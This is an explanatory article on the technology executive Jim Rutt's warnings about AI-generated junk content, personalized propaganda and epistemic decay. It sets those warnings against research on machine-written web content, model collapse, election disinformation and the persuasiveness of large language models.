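# Jim Rutt on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and synthetic content

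## Who Jim Rutt was, and the AI risk he ranked first

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive and podcast host. From 2023 he warned about the effects on public information of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Much of his worry was about large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting language in huge amounts of text. Rutt expected people to use LLMs to bury the internet in junk, which he called the "flood of sludge", and to write propaganda tailored to individual voters. He also expected more fraud using deepfakes, recordings made or altered by AI that pass for real ones. He thought all this would contribute to what he called epistemological decay, a society's loss of the ability to tell what is true. He rated this decay as more likely to do serious harm than any other AI risk on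 his list, including a superhuman machine killing everyone.

In 1980 Rutt joined The Source, one of the first online services for consumers. There he helped develop early e-mail and bulletin boards and invented a program that let customers publish their own material, according to the Krasnow Institute's *Jim Rutt*, a biography from his time as a trustee. At the Thomson Corporation, a business publisher, he founded a laboratory for internet and language technology in 1994 and became the first chief technology officer in 1997. Network Solutions, which ran the .com, .net and .org domains, hired him in 1999, and he was its chief executive when VeriSign bought it. He then did research at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for the study of complex systems, and became its chairman in 2010, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*. In *EP 327* of his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, he recalled hacking telephones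 in the 1970s, mostly by pretending to be somebody else, and finding it remarkably easy. He died at home on May 27, 2026, aged 72, according to The Whirl's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026), written by podcast hosts who had known him. He had brain cancer, and according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he was still releasing episodes right up to the end.

### The lists of 2023 and 2024

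Rutt went through his AI risks at length at least twice, and the lists differ. The earlier one had six entries, and he gave it to the interviewer Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Episode 160*, released on June 1, 2023.

Rutt began with a machine that designs ever smarter successors until one of them wipes out humanity, which he named "Yudkowsky risk" after the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His second risk was people deliberately doing bad things with narrow AI, his term for AI short of human-level general ability. His main example was China's use of facial recognition, and he added that LLMs would soon help make advertising more powerful. The third, which he took from the thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger, was that AI would speed up "Game A", Rutt's name for the present economic and political order, which he believed was on course to destroy itself. He credited two more to Forrest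 Landry, a frequent guest on his show. One was that people would hand decisions to machines until they lost the ability to make decisions themselves, and the other was that computing would crowd out living things over a century or more. Finally, he thought LLMs would distance people further from reality.

The decay of public knowledge is not among the six. The closest is the worry about living further from reality, but by this Rutt meant alienation, not falsehood. His examples were virtual worlds and AI assistants, though he also wanted people to use those assistants to filter out junk.

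Machine-made spam came up earlier in the conversation. Greenberg said he had filled a Facebook post with words like "Bitcoin" and "wealth" to see whether it would attract bots, and it drew more than a hundred. Rutt agreed that much worse was coming, including disinformation, but he treated the problem as a practical nuisance, comparable to the e-mail spam of the mid-1990s, which better filters had brought under control. When Greenberg asked which risk worried him most, Rutt would not name one.

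About nine months later he asked a fellow podcaster, Vance Crowe, to interview him on the same subject. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231* is undated, but Rutt mentions that Nvidia had announced its Blackwell chips two days before, which puts the recording at about March 20, 2024. He says there are eight risks, then nine, so the table is based on his descriptions rather than his numbering.

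| Risk | 2023 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse of narrow AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI speeding up "Game A" | Yes | Yes |
| People losing skills and judgment to machines | Yes | Yes |
| Computing crowding out living things | Yes | No |
| Life at a further remove from reality | Yes | No |
| Lost jobs and growing inequality | No | Yes |
| Flood of sludge | No, though he discussed it | Yes |
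| Epistemological decay | No | Yes |
| Government unable to keep up | No | Yes |

In 2024 he classified personalized propaganda and deepfake scams as misuse. He listed sludge separately, and described epistemological decay as what sludge becomes when people use it to target other people's beliefs.

### Why he put epistemological decay first

Near the end, Crowe asked which dangers were more likely than others. Rutt said misuse of narrow AI was already happening and that it called for legislation, better-informed police and some household precautions. He then said the decay was the danger most likely to "bite us in a serious way."

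Rutt argues that LLMs make it cheap to produce bad information in a great many versions. This includes disinformation, which people create or spread knowing it is false, and misinformation, which people pass along without intending to deceive. It also includes conspiracy theories and pages that exist only to hold readers' attention long enough to show them an ad. In his view, enough of this poisons public discussion. Citizens who rely on that discussion can then no longer make reasonable judgments about where their society is going, and important decisions are made badly or not at all.

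A good government might make up for some of that, but Rutt thought the American one could not. He told Crowe that the framers wrote the Constitution in 1787 for about three million people, when the largest company in the country had a hundred employees and a message took five or six weeks to get from New York to London. He had watched members of Congress question witnesses about social media, which is fairly simple compared with AI, and concluded that they didn't understand it at all. He thought there was close to zero chance that a senator would make intelligent decisions about the risks on his list. He wanted a new political structure that would bring better people into government, but he doubted that Americans would build one in time.

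Rutt described a combination of decaying public judgment, a general slide into stupidity, and eighteenth-century government as "our number one risk to cause a very major screw up." He also said that without better government there was little hope of dealing with any of the other risks. He was ranking the risks by likelihood, not claiming that bad information is worse than extinction, and a public that cannot weigh evidence will choose badly about everything else on the list, including superintelligence.

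One of his two examples was the COVID-19 pandemic, when he thought constant disinformation, misinformation and conspiracy theories completely changed how people thought about vaccines. He believed this could not have happened before the internet, and that it would be worse the next time, with LLMs available to write the material.

The other was TikTok, which he called the worst cesspool of bad ideas at the time. He said giving it to a 12-year-old was as bad as giving the child cigarettes, and maybe worse. Partly from his experience designing online products, he thought the app was brilliant at addicting people, after which it could feed them anything. To protect himself, he quit social media for six months every year. He told Crowe that he could see through the manipulation for about a month after coming back, but then it slowly drew him in again.

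### How well the argument holds up

The problem with both examples is that they predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The pandemic's vaccine rumors spread in 2020 and 2021. TikTok does use an older kind of AI, machine learning that picks which videos each person sees, but people made the videos. The examples show that public judgment can deteriorate without LLMs.

Most of the recent drop in measles, mumps and rubella vaccination among American kindergartners also came before ChatGPT existed. Coverage fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to about 93% in 2021–22 and 92.5% in 2024–25, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Checkups that families missed during the pandemic probably account for part of the early drop. Vaccine panics can also spread without the internet. After 1998, a false claim linking the same vaccine to autism spread through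 Britain largely through newspapers and television, and coverage in England fell to about 80%.

Trust in the news has followed a similar pattern. In September 2025 Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. That was the lowest share since Gallup first asked the question in the 1970s, but it had already fallen to 32% in 2016. The poll is an imperfect measure of what worried Rutt, because people who distrust the news are not necessarily ignorant. Rutt himself told Crowe that every mainstream outlet was biased and that none was doing a good job, which would put him among the majority who distrust the news.

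Rutt was probably right that something had gone wrong, but his evidence does little to show whether AI is driving it. He offered no measurement to support his impression that American society was getting worse at carrying things out. His claim about AI is a forecast that LLMs will make an existing problem worse.

The best-known experimental evidence on that goes against him. In September 2024, half a year after Rutt gave his ranking, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* in *Science*. They asked more than two thousand Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Each then had a short conversation with an LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue the person out of the belief using facts that answered that person's own evidence. Belief fell by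 about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later, though many psychologists had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence. The LLM repaired the kind of damage that Rutt expected LLMs to do, and it worked because it could tailor its reply to each person, the same ability that made him nervous about propaganda.

Costello and several colleagues then tested the reverse in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). A model told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief about as much as a debunking model lowered it. A corrective conversation afterward undid the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at misleading people, which suggests that the truth has some advantage, at least when whoever sets up the model wants it to be accurate.

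In both experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. Somebody watching conspiracy videos alone has no debunker to talk to, and whoever pays for a propaganda bot is unlikely to instruct it to be accurate. Rutt's forecast therefore remains unsettled, though it is no longer eccentric. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Costello, Pennycook and Rand, describes advances in AI as a risk to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

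### Why he still opposed slowing AI down

Despite these risks, Rutt didn't want AI development to slow down, chiefly because he thought nobody could make it happen. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was "like a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". The basic code for building an LLM was public. Training one cost many millions of dollars, but a single cryptocurrency millionaire could afford that, and Rutt expected the cost to halve every year.

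With Crowe he gave a more general reason, the multipolar trap, in which competition pushes everyone into a dangerous move that nobody wants to make. If the United States slows down, China won't, so the United States doesn't. He thought commercial artists faced a small version of the same trap, since those who refused to use image generators would lose work to those who used them.

In 2023 Rutt was just as relaxed about open-source models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Greenberg pointed out that a company selling access to its model can notice bad actors and try to shut them out, but nobody can do that once the model is on a user's own machine. Rutt replied that this worried him "not so much." He expected open models to help people outside the big companies build alternatives to Game A, and he was thinking of putting money into some of the projects. In 2024 he still leaned toward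 openness because he distrusted small closed organizations (he mentioned the Chinese army and the US National Security Agency), but by then he called the matter an open question.

The openness Rutt favored is in tension with his warnings, because unmonitored models are well suited to producing sludge and propaganda, and openness removes one of the few checks on such misuse. He would presumably have replied that this check was going to fail anyway, and that the effort should go into defenses such as personal information agents, the AI filters he hoped everyone would have. That position is consistent, but Greenberg had asked whether misuse worried him, not whether anyone could stop it.

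Rutt didn't dismiss the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 he discussed a proposed treaty against building superintelligence with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an advocate of the treaty. Rutt tentatively called the treaty a mistake. He argued that economic and military competition would probably defeat it, and that the campaign for it would draw attention away from people doing terrible things with weaker AI, such as engineering a virus.

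Rutt instead proposed a "priesthood of the power supply" with authority to cut electricity to any sizable data center where it suspected something dangerous, and to whole regions if necessary. Soares thought this even less likely to work than a treaty. Soares also denied that the two dangers compete for attention, because in his experience politicians who become aware of one start to notice the other. Rutt's proposal weakens his own case a little, because someone who thinks the world could agree to supervise its power plants can't be quite certain that AI is unstoppable.

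### Harms now, human-level AI later

Timing also helps to explain the ranking. Rutt told Greenberg in 2023 that the consensus, as he understood it, put human-level AI perhaps 20 years away, though some people said five. In 2024 he gave Crowe his own range of 10 to 20 years and doubted those who said three to five. Epistemological decay, by contrast, did not require better AI, since the sludge was "already rolling at a pretty good rate" and the scams had begun.

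By October 2025 he was somewhat less sure of the gap. He still bet that LLMs alone would not reach superintelligence. But he had been testing them on scientific theory, and that August he had seen the best two start to reason like a middling doctoral student. He thought this skill and their ability to write code might let them find the design that would come after LLMs.

He seems never to have redone the ranking. When he referred back to his list in the conversation with Soares, he singled out misuse as something that could end human life before superintelligence arrived. He was still concerned with decay, though, and opened that episode by recommending his latest essay, on "Our Collapsing Epistemic Commons". In early 2026, in *EP 332 Worldviews*, an interview about his life, Rutt still named advertising among the forces behind a destructive kind of growth. He had told Greenberg three years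 earlier that paying for the internet with advertising was close to the root of most of the evil online.

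## Cheap machine-made junk: the "flood of sludge"

Rutt blamed advertising for the flood of sludge and traced the problem back to about 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT. He explained this most fully in spring 2024 on The Jim Rutt Show, talking to Alex Fink, the founder of Otherweb, a service that uses AI to pick out news worth reading. Until about 2000, Rutt said, a website cost more to build and run than it could earn from ads. Then computers, networks and software became cheap enough that a skilled operator could just about live on advertising alone. A few years later, Fink added, advertisers learned to track every click, so publishers could see which pages made money and produce more like them. Rutt remembered buying print ads when nobody knew which half of them worked, and he thought this had taken some of the pressure off publishers to chase attention.

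### How junk became profitable

LLMs then made the writing itself cheap. Suppose, for example, that a page earns one cent in advertising from each reader. If a freelancer charges $100 to write it, the page needs 10,000 readers to break even. If an LLM writes it for ten cents, it needs ten. A page that only 50 people open would lose $99.50 with the freelancer but make 40 cents with the LLM. The owner could publish 100,000 pages like it and earn $40,000, even if none of them were any good.

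Rutt's own example came from Vance Crowe, who had told him about reading on and on through a recipe page without ever reaching the recipe. People were writing pages like that long before LLMs, so the story illustrates the incentive better than it illustrates AI, but machine-made versions now exist. In *DeGenTWeb*, the computer scientists He and Govindan (2026) found 18 recipe, home and lifestyle sites whose ad income all went to one Google account. Each site stuck to a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites held more than 290,000 posts.

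Fink had come across the old web address of a camera company where he used to run engineering. The company had probably gone bankrupt and sold the address, and the site now carried 300 articles, all under one name and published on the same day. Fink took them to be AI-written. There seem to be many sites like this. Two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had existed before 2023, and about a third of those had been nearly empty or inactive. One had belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies and later ran posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos.

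Fink found the camera company's address on a marketplace for backlinks, which are links that website owners buy to push their pages higher in search results. Articles like those may serve their purpose even if nobody reads them. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites that carried no ads but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells backlinks. Rutt told Fink that he would ban online advertising if he were dictator of the world, which would put the egg sites out of business but probably not the 32 ad-free ones.

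Advertising also explains only part of why people publish machine-written text. In He and Govindan's broad sample, about 80% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear commercial purpose, compared with 60% of other sites, but only 17% of the mostly machine-written sites used Google's basic advertising service. Many belonged to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses that wanted something on their websites. Rutt's definition of sludge included bad faith, and a plumber who lets an LLM describe his services isn't acting in bad faith. Counts of AI-written pages therefore include a lot of material that Rutt wouldn't have called sludge.

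As further evidence, Rutt told Fink that Google's results were getting worse by the day, and that he had switched to Perplexity, an AI search service, for everything except finding the nearest Mexican restaurant. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, tested a similar complaint by following 7,392 searches for product reviews over a year. The top results did lean toward pages built to rank highly in searches and earn sales commissions. But Google's results improved somewhat during the year, and most of the spam was of a kind that people had been making for years.

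Ads pay as much on false pages as on true ones, so AI content made to earn ad money can also spread the conspiracy theories and disinformation that Rutt feared. Some sites are run for both profit and propaganda. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, describes AI "content farms" as sites that publish machine-written and often inaccurate news to earn ad money or spread propaganda.

### The comparison with email spam

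Rutt based his hope that filters could hold back sludge on the history of email spam. He told Crowe on The Jim Rutt Show that in 1995 and 1996, sending a message cost so little that a fraudulent "Nigerian letter" paid off if one recipient in 100,000 fell for it. He said email was saved by a breakthrough in software that used statistics to tell spam from ordinary mail.

The breakthrough came later than he implied. Mehran Sahami and three colleagues published *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* in 1998. Their filter learned how often words and other features appeared in junk and in wanted mail, then combined those frequencies into a probability that a new message was junk. The method became popular only after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* and reported that his filter missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand. Spammers persisted,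 and in 2009 the security company MessageLabs estimated that nearly 90% of all email was spam.

The correction weakens Rutt's timeline more than his argument. Email did survive, in large part because of filters, along with blocklists and ways to verify senders. But users waited six or seven years for good filters, and spammers kept sending large amounts of spam after that.

That last part matters because Rutt hoped filters would make sludge less profitable. If only 1% of it gets read, he reasoned, it has to be 100 times as effective to pay. In the example above, a filter that blocked 99% of visitors would raise the break-even point from ten attempted visits to 1,000, which is still a tenth of what the freelancer's page needed with no filter.

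Spam was also easier to recognize than LLM prose, which often reads like something a friend or colleague would write. In 2025, He and Govindan's detection system caught nearly all the test sites they had made with an AI tool from the website company Wix. Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, and the system caught none of the 67 sites they then made with it. Pangram, a commercial detector, still recognized them, but using it on a large scale would have cost more than 300 times as much. A personal filter could look for useless content, whoever or whatever wrote it, though that takes more judgment than counting words.

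The incentives also differ. An email provider that lets spam through annoys its customers and earns nothing from the spam, but a social network or video site can sell ads next to sludge as long as people keep looking at it. This is a good argument for Rutt's idea that the filter should work for the user, and a reason to doubt that platforms will supply such a filter unprompted.

### The dates Rutt gave

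Rutt said on Clearer Thinking that the flood of sludge would "exponentially grow from this point forward." The news he mentions suggests that the conversation was recorded in about April 2023. His forecasts of 90 days, six months and two years were for how soon people would start using filtering software to reach online content.

Rutt had told the builder of a small social network that within 90 days the most advanced customers would refuse to use any platform their own software couldn't connect to. He withdrew this prediction while talking to Greenberg, and he was right to, because the big platforms were making it harder for outside software to connect. Twitter had started charging for access, and Reddit's new prices forced the popular app Apollo to close at the end of June.

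He then said there would be examples of such filters within six months, "for sure." By October 2023 there were some, by a loose standard. Perplexity was answering questions from web pages, and Otherweb was filtering news. Neither screened all of a user's feeds, which was what Rutt had described. In 2024 he was still telling young entrepreneurs that whoever built one could make a trillion dollars, so he presumably didn't think anyone had done it yet.

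Rutt forecast that within two years, by the spring of 2025, people would "probably" be reaching online content through an extra layer. He was about half right. By then Google was showing AI summaries above search results to more than a billion people a month. But Google runs that layer and depends on advertising revenue, so it is hardly the user's own defense against advertisers. Most people were still scrolling social media feeds with no filter of their own.

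### How much of the web is machine-written

The flood of machine-made text arrived when predicted. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training. They ran the pages through detection software and corrected for its mistakes, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing LLM text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

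"Exponentially" was a fair description of the growth at first, but later it was too strong. Calculating back from those rates gives a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. The share grew about fivefold in the first two years but only doubled in the next year and a half.

Other researchers got quite different numbers from the same archive. They include Pew Research Center, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and the marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

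| Source | What they counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written prose, January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

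Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. Most of the web is old, and when Pew looked only at pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share rose to more than a third. Graphite counted only new articles with a hidden label that publishers add to help search engines, which probably tilts the sample toward commercial sites.

Pew found 10% on English pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages a month later. Age doesn't explain the difference, and both used the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected for the detector's errors, but those choices may not account for such a wide gap. The overall level is still uncertain, though both found a clear rise since ChatGPT's release.

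Graphite's most surprising result is that AI's share of new articles has stopped rising. AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 48% after two years, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest when they found that AI articles ranked poorly in search. Alternatively, detectors may be missing text from newer LLMs, which is how He and Govindan tentatively explain a dip in their own data. When Graphite tested its three detectors on articles from recent LLMs, each missed less than 2% on average, but those articles were generated with a simple prompt and had no human editing. AI's share of the whole web can also keep growing while its share of new articles stays flat, because new pages keep diluting the old, human-written ones, and businesses put LLM text on pages that aren't articles.

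NewsGuard counts individual AI-generated news sites rather than estimating their number. It began in April 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots tend to leave behind, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes in *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, and found 49 sites. By March 17, 2026, the total was 3,006, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. The Decoder reported that the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That count is probably far too low, since Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports a separate tally of more than 15,000 in French alone.

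### How much of it people see

Machine-written text is most common on websites that other sites rarely link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI contributed to 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites, which include those of dog walkers, hair salons and roofing contractors. The figure was 11.6% on the few hundred most-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and about 6% on American government and university sites.

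Search engines screen out some of the rest, though it is hard to tell how much. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Axios, in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Some of the gap between Google's 86% and the 50% figure for new articles comes from age rather than filtering, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote.

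Bing looks worse. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. At least one of them appeared in the top ten in 44% of the searches.

Video feeds may let through even more. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account for its *AI Slop Report* (2025) and looked at the first 500 short videos that YouTube served. AI had generated 104 of them (21%). Kapwing classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", a looser category that covers compulsive, low-quality video whether or not AI made it. This was one account with no viewing history, so the result shows what YouTube offers a new user, and regular users may see more or less.

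Kapwing also checked the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 channels, and found 278 that showed nothing but AI slop. Those channels had 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their ad income at about $117 million a year. This is close to the business Rutt described, though he had mostly been talking about text.

### Models that learn from sludge

Rutt told Crowe that the flood would make itself worse, because earlier LLMs would have written a growing share of the web text used to train new ones, much of it to sell ads or spread lies. Crowe wondered how anyone would clean it up, and Rutt agreed it would be hard.

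Four months later, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment on this in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small LLM on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. A model's output contains slightly fewer rare words and unusual facts than its training data, so the next model is trained on fewer still. Errors also build up from one model to the next. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers called this degradation model collapse. When they instead kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the damage was minor.

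Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues followed up on that in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that nobody throws away the old web when new pages appear, so a realistic test should add each generation's output to the existing data. They worked out both cases for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows without limit, reaching *n* times the first model's error after *n* generations. If the data accumulates, each new generation makes up a smaller part of the total and adds less error. The additions shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. Small language models similarly got worse when new data replaced the old and held steady when it accumulated.

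Sludge can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small, constant share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But the effect of synthetic text depends a lot on its quality. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand LLMs for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). When a third of the training text was web pages that another LLM had carefully reworded, models reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than on ordinary web text alone. Developers can choose text like this and filter out the egg sites.

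LLMs have kept improving while the machine-written share of the web grew from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter. Rutt was right that they would train on each other's output, but the decline he feared has not appeared. The computer scientist Dan Klein has a related worry that better filtering won't fix. He told Axios, for *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), that LLMs are smart because of everything people put on the web without LLMs' help, and asked what would fuel them if people stopped doing that.

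## Personalized propaganda and elections

Rutt was thinking about targeted political messages before LLMs could write them well. In the September 2020 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Renée DiResta on Social Media Warfare*, he interviewed DiResta, who studied online influence campaigns at Stanford. Her team was looking for false claims about how and when to vote. Rutt pointed out that a campaign could show such claims only to the other side's voters by microtargeting, or choosing who sees an ad by their traits and interests. He called this a "pretty powerful combination." He had registered with Facebook as a political advertiser, mostly for fun, but never ran a political ad.

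Foreign interference seemed to bother Rutt less. DiResta described how Russian operatives set up two Facebook pages in 2016, one for Texas secessionists and one for supporters of Islam, and got both groups to protest on the same street. Rutt called this a very dirty trick but said he hoped the United States did the same in Iran. It wasn't obvious to him why stirring up another country's culture wars should be illegal, or even wrong.

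They also discussed GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that both had tried. DiResta wondered whether propagandists would keep hiring people to write posts or have one person pick the best of an LLM's output. Rutt thought GPT-3 could probably manage a reply on Twitter but not an 800-word opinion piece.

### The forecast for 2024

On Clearer Thinking in 2023, Rutt predicted that combining LLMs with scientific models of how people think would make advertising more powerful. He applied the idea to politics in a conversation with Vance Crowe that The Jim Rutt Show released on March 27, 2024. Platforms already knew their users in great detail, he said, and LLMs could now write an ad for each of them. A campaign that used to choose among a dozen ready-made ads could, for example, send a trucker a message about diesel prices and his retired neighbor one about Medicare, each in a tone that suited the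 reader.

Rutt told Crowe he suspected that the presidential election that November "may go to whoever figures out how to do personalized political propaganda best." He didn't say which side that would be, and he hedged so much, with words like "suspect," "may" and "might," that no result could have proved him wrong. But the forecast depends on whether either campaign gained a real lead in personalized messages and whether such messages work much better than ordinary ones, both of which researchers can check.

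### The precedents of 2012 and 2016

As a precedent, Rutt told Crowe that some people believed Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney in 2012 because his team understood social media better. Obama's campaign did have an unusual Facebook tool that asked supporters to contact particular friends in swing states. Campaign officials told *Time* that more than 600,000 supporters had used it to make about five million contacts.

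But Obama won by almost four points, and researchers who have tried to measure the campaign's effects mostly credit older methods. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (2018), Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler compared people who saw the same television ads but lived on opposite sides of a border between a heavily contested state and one that was not. They estimated that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout in the most contested states by seven or eight points, mainly through traditional work such as knocking on doors. Changing people's minds is harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

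Even if the Facebook tool did help, it is an odd precedent for machine-written propaganda, because its messages came from friends, which was probably the main reason people read them.

Rutt later cited another precedent, telling Alex Fink on The Jim Rutt Show that the Russians had been only semi-competent in 2016 and that the big effect came from teenagers in Macedonia who were in it for the money. In November 2016, BuzzFeed News traced more than a hundred pro-Trump websites to the Macedonian town of Veles, where young people were earning advertising income from made-up stories.

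Rutt was at least partly right about the Russians. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the posts in their Twitter feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russia's best-known troll farm, and the researchers found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. But the troll farm was separate from Russian military intelligence, which hacked and leaked Democratic Party emails. Rutt didn't mention those leaks to Fink, though DiResta had told him in 2020 that they had a remarkable effect on what voters were discussing just before the election.

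His claim about the Macedonians looks weaker. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated that the average American adult had seen and remembered about one fake story, from any source. For fake news to have decided the election, that story would have needed to be as persuasive as 36 television ads. The Macedonians also showed everyone the same stories, which fit what Rutt called sludge better than they fit personalized propaganda.

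### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, describe an analysis of 50 countries that held national elections in 2024. Researchers found AI-generated election content in 80% of them and judged its role harmful in 69% of the cases, for example because it spread misleading stories. These findings don't show whether the content changed any votes.

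India came closest to what Rutt had described. *WIRED* reported that campaigns there made more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices in the two months before voting began, and some of the calls greeted voters by name. In a much smaller American attempt, Shamaine Daniels's unsuccessful primary campaign for Congress in Pennsylvania used an AI phone canvasser named Ashley that could hold a conversation. Ashley's longest conversation had lasted about three minutes when Daniels was interviewed for Tech Policy Press's *Forget Deepfakes*.

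American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other country, but they thought AI was speeding up influence campaigns rather than transforming them. OpenAI closed the accounts of an Iranian group that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments, posing as progressives in some and conservatives in others. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

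Deepfakes were fewer than many people had feared. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined a *WIRED* collection from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the 78, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for instance with ordinary editing software. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

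The political fakes that people find are rarely personalized. Of the 112 cases in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had said or done, usually with fake video or audio. A fake policy announcement, for example, is meant for everybody. But personalized fakes may seem rare partly because outsiders can find a viral video much more easily than a private message to one voter.

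The American result gives little support to Rutt's forecast. Between 2020 and 2024 the vote moved about six points toward Donald Trump nationally, but only about three in Pennsylvania, where the campaigns spent the most on advertising. If better propaganda had won him the election, the swing should have been larger where his campaign aimed it. Kamala Harris's campaign may have offset some of the effect of his propaganda there, but inflation and other national concerns explain a nationwide swing more easily than a secret advantage in writing campaign messages.

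It is too early for a good analysis of the November 3, 2026 midterms, partly because states take months to release full records of who voted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to text back and forth with voters. But two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, still saw no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency had access to the technology.

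### How persuasive LLMs are

LLMs do change minds when people agree to talk to them. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two large studies published together in December 2025. In the *Nature* study, more than 2,000 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a bot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters a little over two points. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the American effects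 were weaker but still present a month later, though the bots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was much bigger, with nearly 77,000 people each talking with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more convincing, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. Arguments packed with facts worked best, but the LLMs tended to be less accurate when they included more facts.

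Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

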